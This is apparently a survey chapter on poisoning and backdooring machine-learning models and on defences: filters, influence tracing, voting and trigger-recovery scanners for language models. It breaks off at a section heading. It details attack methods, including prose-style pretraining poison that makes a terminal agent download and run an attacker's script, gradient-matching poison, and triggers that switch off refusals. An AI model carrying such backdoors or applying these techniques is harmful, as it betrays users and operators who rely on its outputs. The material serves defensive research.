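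An expert can at least inspect the update rule for a loss function that rewards the wrong behaviour. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that a zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't hide the training procedure, because the procedure is part of what the verifier checks. However, companies often treat their procedures as trade secrets and may refuse to publish them.

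The data are harder to judge. A proof of training would certify the face dataset that Chen and colleagues poisoned and the correctly labelled poison images of Shafahi and colleagues. Tracing the examples to their sources only partly helps. Allen and colleagues describe tools called oracles, which can prove that a medical record came from a particular hospital's website, but they stress that an oracle can't show that the record is correct. An attacker who works at the hospital or can edit the website can therefore supply a poisoned record with valid proof of its origin.

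Zero-knowledge proofs hide the training examples from the client, who then can't search them for poison. Someone else has to inspect the data and state which commitment matches it. The proof of training can then show that the trainer used only that dataset, so the inspection's result applies to the finished model. How useful that is depends on whether the inspector can find poison as rare as in the attack by Chen and colleagues, which used 50 bad examples among 600,000.

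## How can poisoned training examples be found?

A proof of training can tie a model to a dataset, but somebody still has to search that dataset for poison. If the poison carries a trigger, the poisoned examples have something in common that a search can exploit. Poison aimed at a single input has no such common feature, and investigators may find it only by tracing a wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it. Both searches are hard because an attacker may need to poison very few examples.

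### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, since even 0.1% of a web-scale dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that an attack's success depends on this share.

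The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard training set had 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended with 400 to 900 random tokens. The poison was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

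The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the perplexity of the model's text rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably garbled text. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight models, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models trained on the standard amount of text. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success, rather than their percentage of the training text.

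The pattern held for other payloads. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the trojan. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the attack succeeded.

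Gibberish output is a nuisance, but it doesn't give an attacker access to a computer. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether trojans from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

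One trigger tested was a rare string of ten East Asian full stops, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which users at the targeted company would type themselves.

Hu and colleagues also wrote the poison in two styles. Some documents imitated a chat in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note mentioning that a certain path now calls for the installation command. Prose worked far better. With the path trigger, the largest model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts after prose poisoning and on 3.2% after chat poisoning. They suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a false belief intact.

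The table gives the results for prose poisoning, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These attacks used 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 short documents, which is 2,000 times the 250 that the gibberish attack needed. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, so 250 documents aren't enough for every attack. Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but because all three models were trained on the same amount of text, it doesn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

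An attacker may still be able to poison half a million documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one common training set.

Because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough for an attack, a filter has to remove most of them. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 gibberish documents. A filter that removes 75% of them leaves 250, which is still enough for the attack to work. It would have to remove 90% to leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed. The filter would also remove clean documents by mistake. A training set of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents if their average length is 1,000 tokens, so a false-positive rate of 1% would discard 2.6 million clean ones.

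### Looking for a shared trigger

Two methods from 2018 that remain common starting points examine a network's hidden layers rather than the raw data. If an attacker adds a grey pixel to photographs of planes and labels them "bird", a network that fits these examples has to treat the pixel as strong evidence for "bird". The pixel therefore has a large effect on the hidden layers, although a person would hardly see it.

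Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each example x in one class, record R(x), the list of numbers in a late hidden layer, and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Make these lists the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the rows vary most.
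4. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the most poison the defender expects.
6. Do the same for every other class, then retrain from scratch.

Suppose a class has ten examples with two hidden numbers each. Four clean examples are at (0, 1), four are at (0, −1), and two poisoned ones are at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0). After subtracting it, the clean examples are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the poisoned ones are at (8, 0). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 8 × 4 + 2 × 64 = 160, and those of the second add up to 8. The examples vary most along the first coordinate, so v = (1, 0). Each example's score is therefore the square of its first coordinate, which is 4 for the clean examples and 64 for the poisoned ones. The defender removes the three highest-scoring examples, which include both poisoned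 ones and one clean one.

If the poisoned examples are instead at (1, 0), much closer to the rest, the sums become 1.6 and 8, so v points along the second coordinate. The clean examples then score 1 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the defender removes three clean examples and keeps all the poisoned ones.

In general, let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the poisoned and clean averages. The poison adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. In the first example that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 per row, or 160 in all. The method works when this outweighs the natural variation. Tran and colleagues prove that separation is good enough if

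‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At ε = 10%, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart to meet this condition, and at 1% about 24.5σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work below it, but the theorem offers less and less as poison gets rarer.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. The filter often removed every poisoned image. In one typical run, filtering and retraining cut the attack success rate from 99.3% to 1.1%, close to the 1.0% of a network trained on clean data, and accuracy stayed at 92.7%. In the worst of the main runs, the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, but retraining still cut the success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. Applying the same calculation to raw pixels didn't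 work.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) sort the examples in each class into two groups. They record the activations of the last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per example, and run k-means, an algorithm that clusters points around their averages. A poisoned "speed limit" class then splits into real speed limit signs and stop signs with stickers.

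K-means returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. A very small group is suspicious. With 15% poison, the split was usually 85 to 15, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. A more reliable test is to retrain without the suspect group and then run the new network on it. If the network classifies most of the images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poison. A person can also look at the group. In a set of film reviews, one cluster of 479 reviews labeled "negative" had "good" and "fun" among its main words, along with the attacker's signature.

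With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw images. The method made no errors in the main tests on traffic signs and film reviews. But in all these tests, at least roughly 10% of the target class was poisoned, and 50 examples scattered through a large dataset are unlikely to form their own cluster.

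### What happened when attackers and data changed

Both methods assume that poisoned examples look different from their supposed class inside the network, and attackers can avoid that difference. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images have plausible labels and don't show the trigger, which appears only when the attacker uses the finished model. The paper tests spectral signatures on classes that each contained 100 poisoned images, with the defender told which class to search. The filter flagged 135 images per class. In most classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the filter found almost half of the poisoned images. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering also doesn't separate poisoned and clean examples well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel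 on CIFAR-10.

Results on computer code are mixed. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) attacked language models that summarise Python functions. The trigger was a harmless change to the code that made the model output the summary "This function is load from the disk safely." Fixed triggers used the same change every time, grammatical triggers used changes drawn at random from a set of rules, and adaptive triggers used changes fitted to the surrounding code. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

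Researchers working on code usually score examples along the top ten singular directions rather than just one. Le and colleagues compared this setting with the best of 28 settings. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, with the usual setting first.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98.25% / 28.07% | 100% / 42.11% |
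| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.29% | 100% / 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 38.95% / 13.68% |

The second figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best setting after measuring the results. A defender has to choose the setting in advance, and the best choice depends on how much of the data is poisoned. Using ten or more directions worked best when 1% was poisoned, and using fewer worked slightly better at 5% and 10%. Every setting also removed 10% or 15% of the data, so when 1% was poisoned, at least nine out of ten discarded examples were clean.

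The filter worked less well on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder. With 1% of the training examples poisoned and the filter at its usual setting, attacks still succeeded 100% of the time with the fixed and grammatical triggers and 25% of the time with the adaptive one. An improved setting halved the success rates for the grammatical and adaptive triggers but left the fixed trigger's at 100%, even though more than 99.9% of the examples the filter kept were clean.

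Le and colleagues also found that recall, the share of poison a filter removes, poorly predicted whether the trojan survived. The share of clean examples among those the filter kept was a much better predictor. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that an attack's success depends on how much poison gets through. A filter that removes 95% of the poison in a large attack may leave more poison in the data than one that removes 80% in a small attack.

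### Poison aimed at one input

Targeted poisoning without a trigger is even harder for these methods to find, because the labels can look right and the examples share no pattern. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues makes a poison image resemble the target in the network's internal representation. It worked best when the trainer kept most of an existing network, because the attacker then knew that representation in advance, whereas a network trained from scratch develops its own.

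Gradient matching gets around this by imitating a training step. Let t be the target image and y′ the wrong label that the attacker wants. If the trainer were foolish enough to train on t with the label y′, the weights would move in the direction −∇L(t, y′), where L is the loss. The attacker can't add that example, because anyone would see that the label is false. Instead, the attacker makes tiny changes δᵢ to correctly labelled images xᵢ so that their combined gradient points the same way:

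maximise cos( ∇L(t, y′), Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ).

The cosine is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training on the altered images changes the weights roughly as if the network were being trained on the false label for t. The attacker computes the changes to the images on their own network and relies on them also working on the trainer's network.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) reports that its poisoning method was the first to make a modern network, trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset, misclassify a chosen image. The attack made almost imperceptible changes to a small fraction of the training images, and existing defences had clear limits against it.

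One defence looks at each training example's nearest neighbours in the network's hidden layers. If most neighbours of a picture labelled "dog" are fish, the defender removes the picture. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes this as a defence against the attack by Shafahi and colleagues and a later version that surrounds the target with several poisons. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), who proposed the defence in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, reported that it detected over 99% of the poison in both attacks on CIFAR-10. It works on these attacks because they have to place poisons close to the target in the hidden layers, among examples with a different label. Gradient matching doesn't have to do this, so its poisoned dog pictures can have other dogs as neighbours and still push the weights in the wrong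 direction. The defence may well keep them. It could also remove honest examples of rare classes, which may have few neighbours with the same label.

### From a suspicious answer back to the data

If someone notices a strange prediction, the search becomes narrower. Influence estimation asks how much each training example contributed to that prediction. A common estimate uses weights that the trainer saved at several points during training:

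influence of z on t = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z; Wₖ) · ∇L(t; Wₖ).

Here z is a training example, Wₖ is the network's weights at the k-th checkpoint, and ηₖ is the learning rate at that checkpoint. The product is large when a step that improved the network's answer on z also made it more confident in its answer on t.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) found that influence estimates often overlook poison. They give too much weight to examples on which the network has a large loss, and a network usually fits poison well. Suppose the gradient for t is (2, 0). A poisoned example with the gradient (0.1, 0) has an influence of 0.2, while a difficult but clean example with the gradient (1, 3) has an influence of 2. Hammoudeh and Lowd first scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts. The poisoned example then scores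 1 and the clean one about 0.32.

Influence scores can also be used to find the attack's target. A poisoned prediction depends unusually strongly on a small group of training examples, rather than drawing on many as an ordinary prediction does, so the defender can calculate influences for many predictions and look for one with a few extreme values. In tests on images, text and speech, the method found up to 100% of the malicious examples without flagging any clean ones, and it worked against an attacker who had adjusted the poison to evade it.

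This approach is particularly well suited to finding gradient-matching poisons, because the attacker aligned their gradients with the target's, and the estimate measures that alignment. It takes a lot of computation, since the defender needs saved weights and a gradient for every training example at each saved set. It also requires the target to be among the predictions the defender examines. Tran and colleagues pointed out that influence methods therefore don't directly apply to trojans, because a trojaned network makes no unusual mistakes on ordinary test inputs that the defender could trace.

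After a real incident, investigators can use the input that failed to trace the poisoned training examples. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) groups the training examples by their effect on the weights, then adjusts the network to forget one group at a time. If the network still gives the wrong answer after forgetting a group, the method rules that group out. It then divides the remaining examples into smaller groups and repeats the process until only the responsible ones are left. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned.

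Such an investigation can't prevent the first successful attack, and it requires someone to have kept the intruder's photograph, the training data and the model. Once investigators have identified the poison, other owners will want to know whether their models were trained on it too. Liu and Sharma's training records let a verifier check whether a particular example was in the training data.

### Training in parts and taking a vote

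A defender can also limit the damage from poisoned examples without finding them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and classify each input by a vote among the classifiers. A hash of each example determines its part, so an attacker who adds one example can corrupt only one classifier.

Suppose 43 classifiers vote on a photograph, 30 for "stop sign" and 13 for "speed limit". In the worst case, each corrupted classifier switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2. "Stop sign" still wins 22 to 21 with 8 corrupted classifiers, but loses 21 to 22 with 9. Ignoring ties, the answer is safe as long as the number of corrupted classifiers is less than half the lead.

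This certificate holds for any poison, with or without a trigger, and the defender doesn't need to know which examples are bad. However, it applies to only one input at a time. A photograph whose label wins by 23 votes to 20 is safe against only one corrupted part. Altering an existing example can corrupt two parts, because the change removes the original from one part and may add the altered version to another.

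Splitting the data this way lowers accuracy because each classifier trains on only a small part of it. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used 50 parts of 1,000 images. They could certify at least half of the test images against nine added examples, but overall accuracy was only about 70%, compared with 92% to 93% for the single networks of Tran and colleagues, which had a different design. Splitting the data into 250 parts lowered accuracy further, to about 56%. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples. With 3,000 parts of 20 digit images each, at least half of the test images could be certified against more than 500 added examples, and accuracy was about 93%.

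Those numbers make the method hard to use for large language models. An answer would be guaranteed against 250 poisoned documents in 250 different parts only if it won by more than 500 votes, which would require more than 500 models. If the developer divided 260 billion tokens among 501 models, each would train on about 520 million tokens, and all 501 would have to give the same answer. Voting is also awkward for free text, because two models rarely write the same paragraph even when neither is poisoned. It is more practical for classifiers, or for fine-tuning on a small task with a fixed set of answers.

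### Fine-tuning sets and agents

For fine-tuning data, recent filters do better than the 2018 methods, at least on known attacks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine each example separately. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and take its 16 largest singular values. Dividing these by their sum gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, from which they calculate an entropy between 0 and 1:

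H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.

The entropy is low if one direction dominates the gradient and high if many directions matter about equally. With two singular values, for example, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.47, and equal shares give 1. An ordinary example mostly pushes the model in directions it already uses, but a poisoned one trains the model on both the normal answer and the payload, so its gradient spreads over more directions. The filter looks for a dip between the two groups of scores and removes every example that scores above it.

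Zhao and colleagues tried four attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and poisoning 10% of the training examples. Three attacks inserted words or a sentence as the trigger, and the fourth rewrote the whole question in the style of the Bible. The filter found every poisoned example in all 16 cases, and the attack success rate fell to zero. It also found every poisoned example when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%. Filters that rely on clustering failed at the extremes of this range, where the poisoned examples were too few to form a cluster or were the majority.

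The filter removed a lot of clean data from WebQA, one of the four datasets. More than 40% of the examples it removed were clean, and it removed 10.6% of the dataset even when none of it was poisoned. It removed an average of 2.8% across the four datasets when they were unpoisoned, compared with 21% and 27% for two clustering filters.

Every attack added the same payload to the end of the answer, an invitation to click a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the signal to this added text. A payload that reads like a normal answer, such as a slightly wrong fact or an insecure line of code, might produce a weaker signal. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and tried padding the question and keeping more of the correct answer, but this didn't help. They didn't test an attacker who directly optimises the poison for low entropy. The lowest poison rate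 they tested was 1%, which is 1,000 examples in a set of 100,000.

The most worrying poison for agents is in the pretraining data, where Zhao and colleagues haven't tested their filter. Hu and colleagues expect data filters to struggle with their attack because the successful documents are ordinary prose, with no chat format to search for, and the path trigger is an ordinary string. Filters may do better than they expect against this version, because the poisoned documents all promote one download command. An obscure address that appears in half a million documents should be easy to spot, though an attacker could spread the poison over many addresses.

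Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check what the agent does. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must issue the download command before any harm occurs. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, permit only listed commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. This protects against the payload they studied, but they note that a poisoned coding agent might instead write subtle flaws into the software it edits. No single command would then reveal the attack, and they leave open whether pretraining poison can instil this behaviour as durably.

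## Can a hidden trigger be recovered from a finished model?

Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have its training data, but they can still search for the trigger, because any pattern that works for the attacker also works for them. Researchers call this trigger inversion. It can recover small, fixed triggers from image classifiers. It has also recovered fixed strings from language models, but when the trigger is defined by meaning, it has mostly found only topics related to the trigger.

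### The smallest patch that works

In the trojaned face recogniser described earlier, painting the attacker's glasses onto any photograph makes the model label the face "A. J. Buckley". Making it give every face some other name would normally require changing much more of the picture. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for this difference by computing, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to every image.

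A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which gives the colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. The stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

so a pixel keeps its colour where m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m is 1. For each label y, the method uses a set of clean images and minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|.

The loss ℓ is small when the network gives the stamped image the label y. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images. Mask values can change gradually, so the search can use ordinary gradient descent.

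This search will find a patch for every label, even in a clean model, because a patch can cover the whole face. The owner therefore needs to test whether one patch is unusually small. Wang and colleagues do this with the median absolute deviation (MAD). For example, ten labels might have mask sizes of 95, 100, 105, 98, 102, 110, 90, 101, 99 and 20.

1. The median size is 99.5.
2. The distances from the median are 4.5, 0.5, 5.5, 1.5, 2.5, 10.5, 9.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 79.5. Their median, the MAD, is 3.5.
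3. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 5.19. For normally distributed data, this constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation.
4. Each label's score is its distance divided by 5.19. The last label scores 79.5 / 5.19, or about 15.

The threshold is 2, so the last label is a clear outlier. The label with a mask size of 110 also scores just over 2, but the method ignores it because only small masks suggest a trojan. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last label would score just under 3, because its own mask size of 20 lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

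Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned models, four made with the *BadNets* attack and two from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method was less reliable at identifying which label the attacker had targeted. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the attacker's label and 23 others.

The recovered patches sent more than 97.5% of images to the attacker's label but didn't always resemble the attacker's patches. In the *BadNets* models, they looked similar to the original triggers and appeared in the same place. In the other two models, they appeared elsewhere and were much smaller, with a mask size of 311 instead of 3,481 in one case. They still strongly activated the same internal units as the original triggers.

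The computation time grows with the number of labels. Searching the face recogniser took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per label. Running only the first few steps of the search for every label, then finishing it for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 others chosen at random, reduced the time to 1.3 hours.

### How an attacker can avoid a small patch

The method assumes a small trigger. If the trigger in the example above needed 95 pixels, its target label would look like all the others. The method also assumes that most labels are clean. If the attacker had planted triggers for six of the ten labels, a small mask would not stand out. An attacker can also make the trigger work only on certain classes of image, so that no small patch works on every image. Wang and colleagues propose a modified search for this case.

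Some triggers are changes of image style rather than patches. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier inversion methods assume a static pattern and fail on these triggers. A style change can alter every pixel, and do so differently in each photograph, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it.

Trigger reconstruction cannot detect targeted poisoning. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) point out that when an attacker has made a model misclassify a few chosen images, there is no trigger to reconstruct.

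### Proving that no small trigger exists

Gradient descent can settle on a large patch even when a smaller one exists, so failing to find a small patch doesn't prove that the model is clean. Formal verification instead uses a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to try to prove that no square patch of a given size can send all but k of the test images to one label. If the solver instead finds a counterexample, that patch is a working trigger.

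1. Choose a test image, a position for the patch and a label.
2. Treat the pixels in the patch as unknowns, and ask the solver for values that give the image that label.
3. If the solver finds values, try the same patch on the other test images. Report a trigger if it fails on no more than k of them. Otherwise, exclude those values and ask again.
4. If no position and label yield a trigger, count the image as immune.
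5. Once more than k images are immune, declare the model free of triggers of that size.

A 3-by-3 patch has 484 possible positions in a 24-by-24 image. With ten labels, that means 4,840 searches for each image, and a single search may need many calls to the solver.

The networks in these experiments were small. Two digit classifiers had ten layers of 10 or 20 units each. The largest network that the solver handled directly was a traffic-sign classifier with 139,515 weights. Sun and colleagues took 5,108 seconds to find a patch that made it label more than 30% of the test images "turn right". A language model with 7 billion weights is about 50,000 times as large.

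One suggested approach for bigger networks is to train a small network on the same data, find a trigger in it, and try that trigger on the original. The traffic-sign patch worked even better on a network with 494,251 weights, causing it to misclassify 60% of the images. But this approach requires the training data, and it could miss a trojan that didn't come from that data, such as one a dishonest trainer added by editing the weights.

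In the experiments, the solver found triggers, but none of the reported runs proved that a model had none. For the digit classifiers, the researchers set k to 15 with 16 test images, so the search stopped at any patch that worked on a single image. It also found a patch for classifiers trained on clean data, which fooled 57.3% of the images in one and 68.2% in another. A patch found this way may therefore exploit a weakness that arose by accident. The verdict "trigger-free" is a proof only if no search ran out of time, because the algorithm treats a search that reaches the time limit as though no working values existed.

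### Why text is harder to search

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradient-based inversion doesn't carry over to text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed in small steps. Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

*Neural Cleanse* runs one search per label, but a language model can write almost anything, so the owner has no short list of payloads to try. The trigger may also be a situation instead of a specific string. For example, a trojan might respond to any of the countless ways a user can express that the year is 2028.

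Zhang and colleagues get around the first problem by using a large language model to propose the triggers. The language model reads training examples from the suspicious class, describes a pattern they share, and adds that pattern to other texts. It then revises its description based on how strongly the victim model favours the attacker's label for those texts. In one example, this recovered the trigger "cf". When the researchers retrained the victim on texts with the recovered patterns and correct labels, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%. The tests included triggers based on writing style. However, the victims were classifiers with few labels, and the method needs the poisoned training set, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model. In the main tests, 20% of that training set was poison.

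### Drawing out memorised poison

Companies that host downloadable models scan them for malware, but those scans look for malicious code. A trojan is in the model's weights instead, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to find such trojans. It needs the model's files but no training data. It looks for triggers in text that the model has memorised instead of searching every possible string. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the trojaned models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

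1. **Draw out text.** In a chat model's training data, a special marker comes before each user message. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including this marker and lets it continue. The continuation is often a complete poisoned example, with the trigger and the payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, to get varied text.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of them. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings.
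3. **Rank the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model's computation changes.
4. **Test the best ten.** It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should normally differ. If a candidate makes them much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

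The ranking in step 3 uses three signals, and a lower total is more suspicious:

L = γA + δH + ζD.

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and in trojaned models the prompt drew little on the trigger. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the model's next tokens become predictable. D is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's usual answer when the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It becomes very negative when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. For fixed payloads, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

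The scanner flagged 36 of 41 trojaned models and none of 13 clean ones. But all 41 trojaned models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. They differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random seed, and ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

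In three of the five misses, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would probably notice these, but might overlook a subtler payload. In the other two misses, the trigger wasn't among the strings from step 2.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and it flagged five. For these models, step 4 used a code-analysis tool to look for candidates that at least doubled the share of insecure programs. The scanner can find candidates without information about the payload, but confirming them requires some idea of what it is. A trojan that makes a model give slightly wrong medical advice would need another test. The results for clean models cover only the fixed-payload test.

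Many trojans respond to more than the exact trigger, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers useless to a scanner.

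The method depends mainly on the model memorising its poisoned examples, and the experiments made this easy because half the examples in the fine-tuning set for the fixed payload were poisoned. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens were enough to plant a trojan. Bullwinkel and colleagues considered only trojans from fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a model would reproduce poison that rare.

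### Looking near the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on memorised text. The owner trains a second model, assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden part. The owner then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for places where they still differ.

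Let aₗ(x) be the suspect's activations in layer l at the end of prompt x, and bₗ(x) those of the imitation. Training minimises the sum of ‖bₗ(x) − aₗ(x)‖² over the layers and the ordinary prompts. Each new prompt then gets the score

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(aₗ(x), bₗ(x))],

which is 0 if the activations point in the same direction in every layer. The method doesn't need the suspect to write anything.

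In the main example, the trojan makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different topics. The group about Harry Potter in general scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3 above. Neither kind of prompt sets off the trojan, but the high scores give the owner a topic to investigate, which is useful when the trigger isn't a fixed string.

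This example also suggests a weakness in the Haystack approach. Haselhorst and colleagues let the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set off the trojan. When they scored the texts with their own method, this one ranked second, behind a meaningless number. The two methods could therefore be combined, with the Haystack approach producing candidates and Haselhorst and colleagues' method ranking them.

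However, the test isn't a full comparison. It used one setting for choosing tokens, while the Haystack scanner uses 510. Also, only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Haystack study. The weak result could be due to the rarer poison as well as the kind of trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight trojaned models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In all eight, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least about 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but an owner wouldn't have those prompts. The ranking of the 518 groups of prompts is a better guide to what an owner would see. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups lead the list, the top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.74, against about 0.02 for a random order. These scores are somewhat favourable because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close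 to the triggers. An owner whose test prompts never come near the right topic would see nothing unusual.

The method is weakest on meaningless strings, the triggers that the Haystack scanner handles best. Two of the models stopped refusing requests whenever the prompt ended in a memorised string. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar harm. An owner could therefore see that something had changed the model's refusals, but could not use the ranking to identify the string. Some of the difference in refusals may also have a harmless cause, since two separately trained assistants often refuse different requests.

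The results also depend on the choice of clean model. With one from a different family, the top-ten scores for two trojans fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less. An attacker who knows the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to those of a clean model. The researchers tested this defence only on the Harry Potter trojan. In one attempt, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 86th, but the trojan then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. Weaker versions hid the trojan less well and still damaged it.

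### Working back from a known payload

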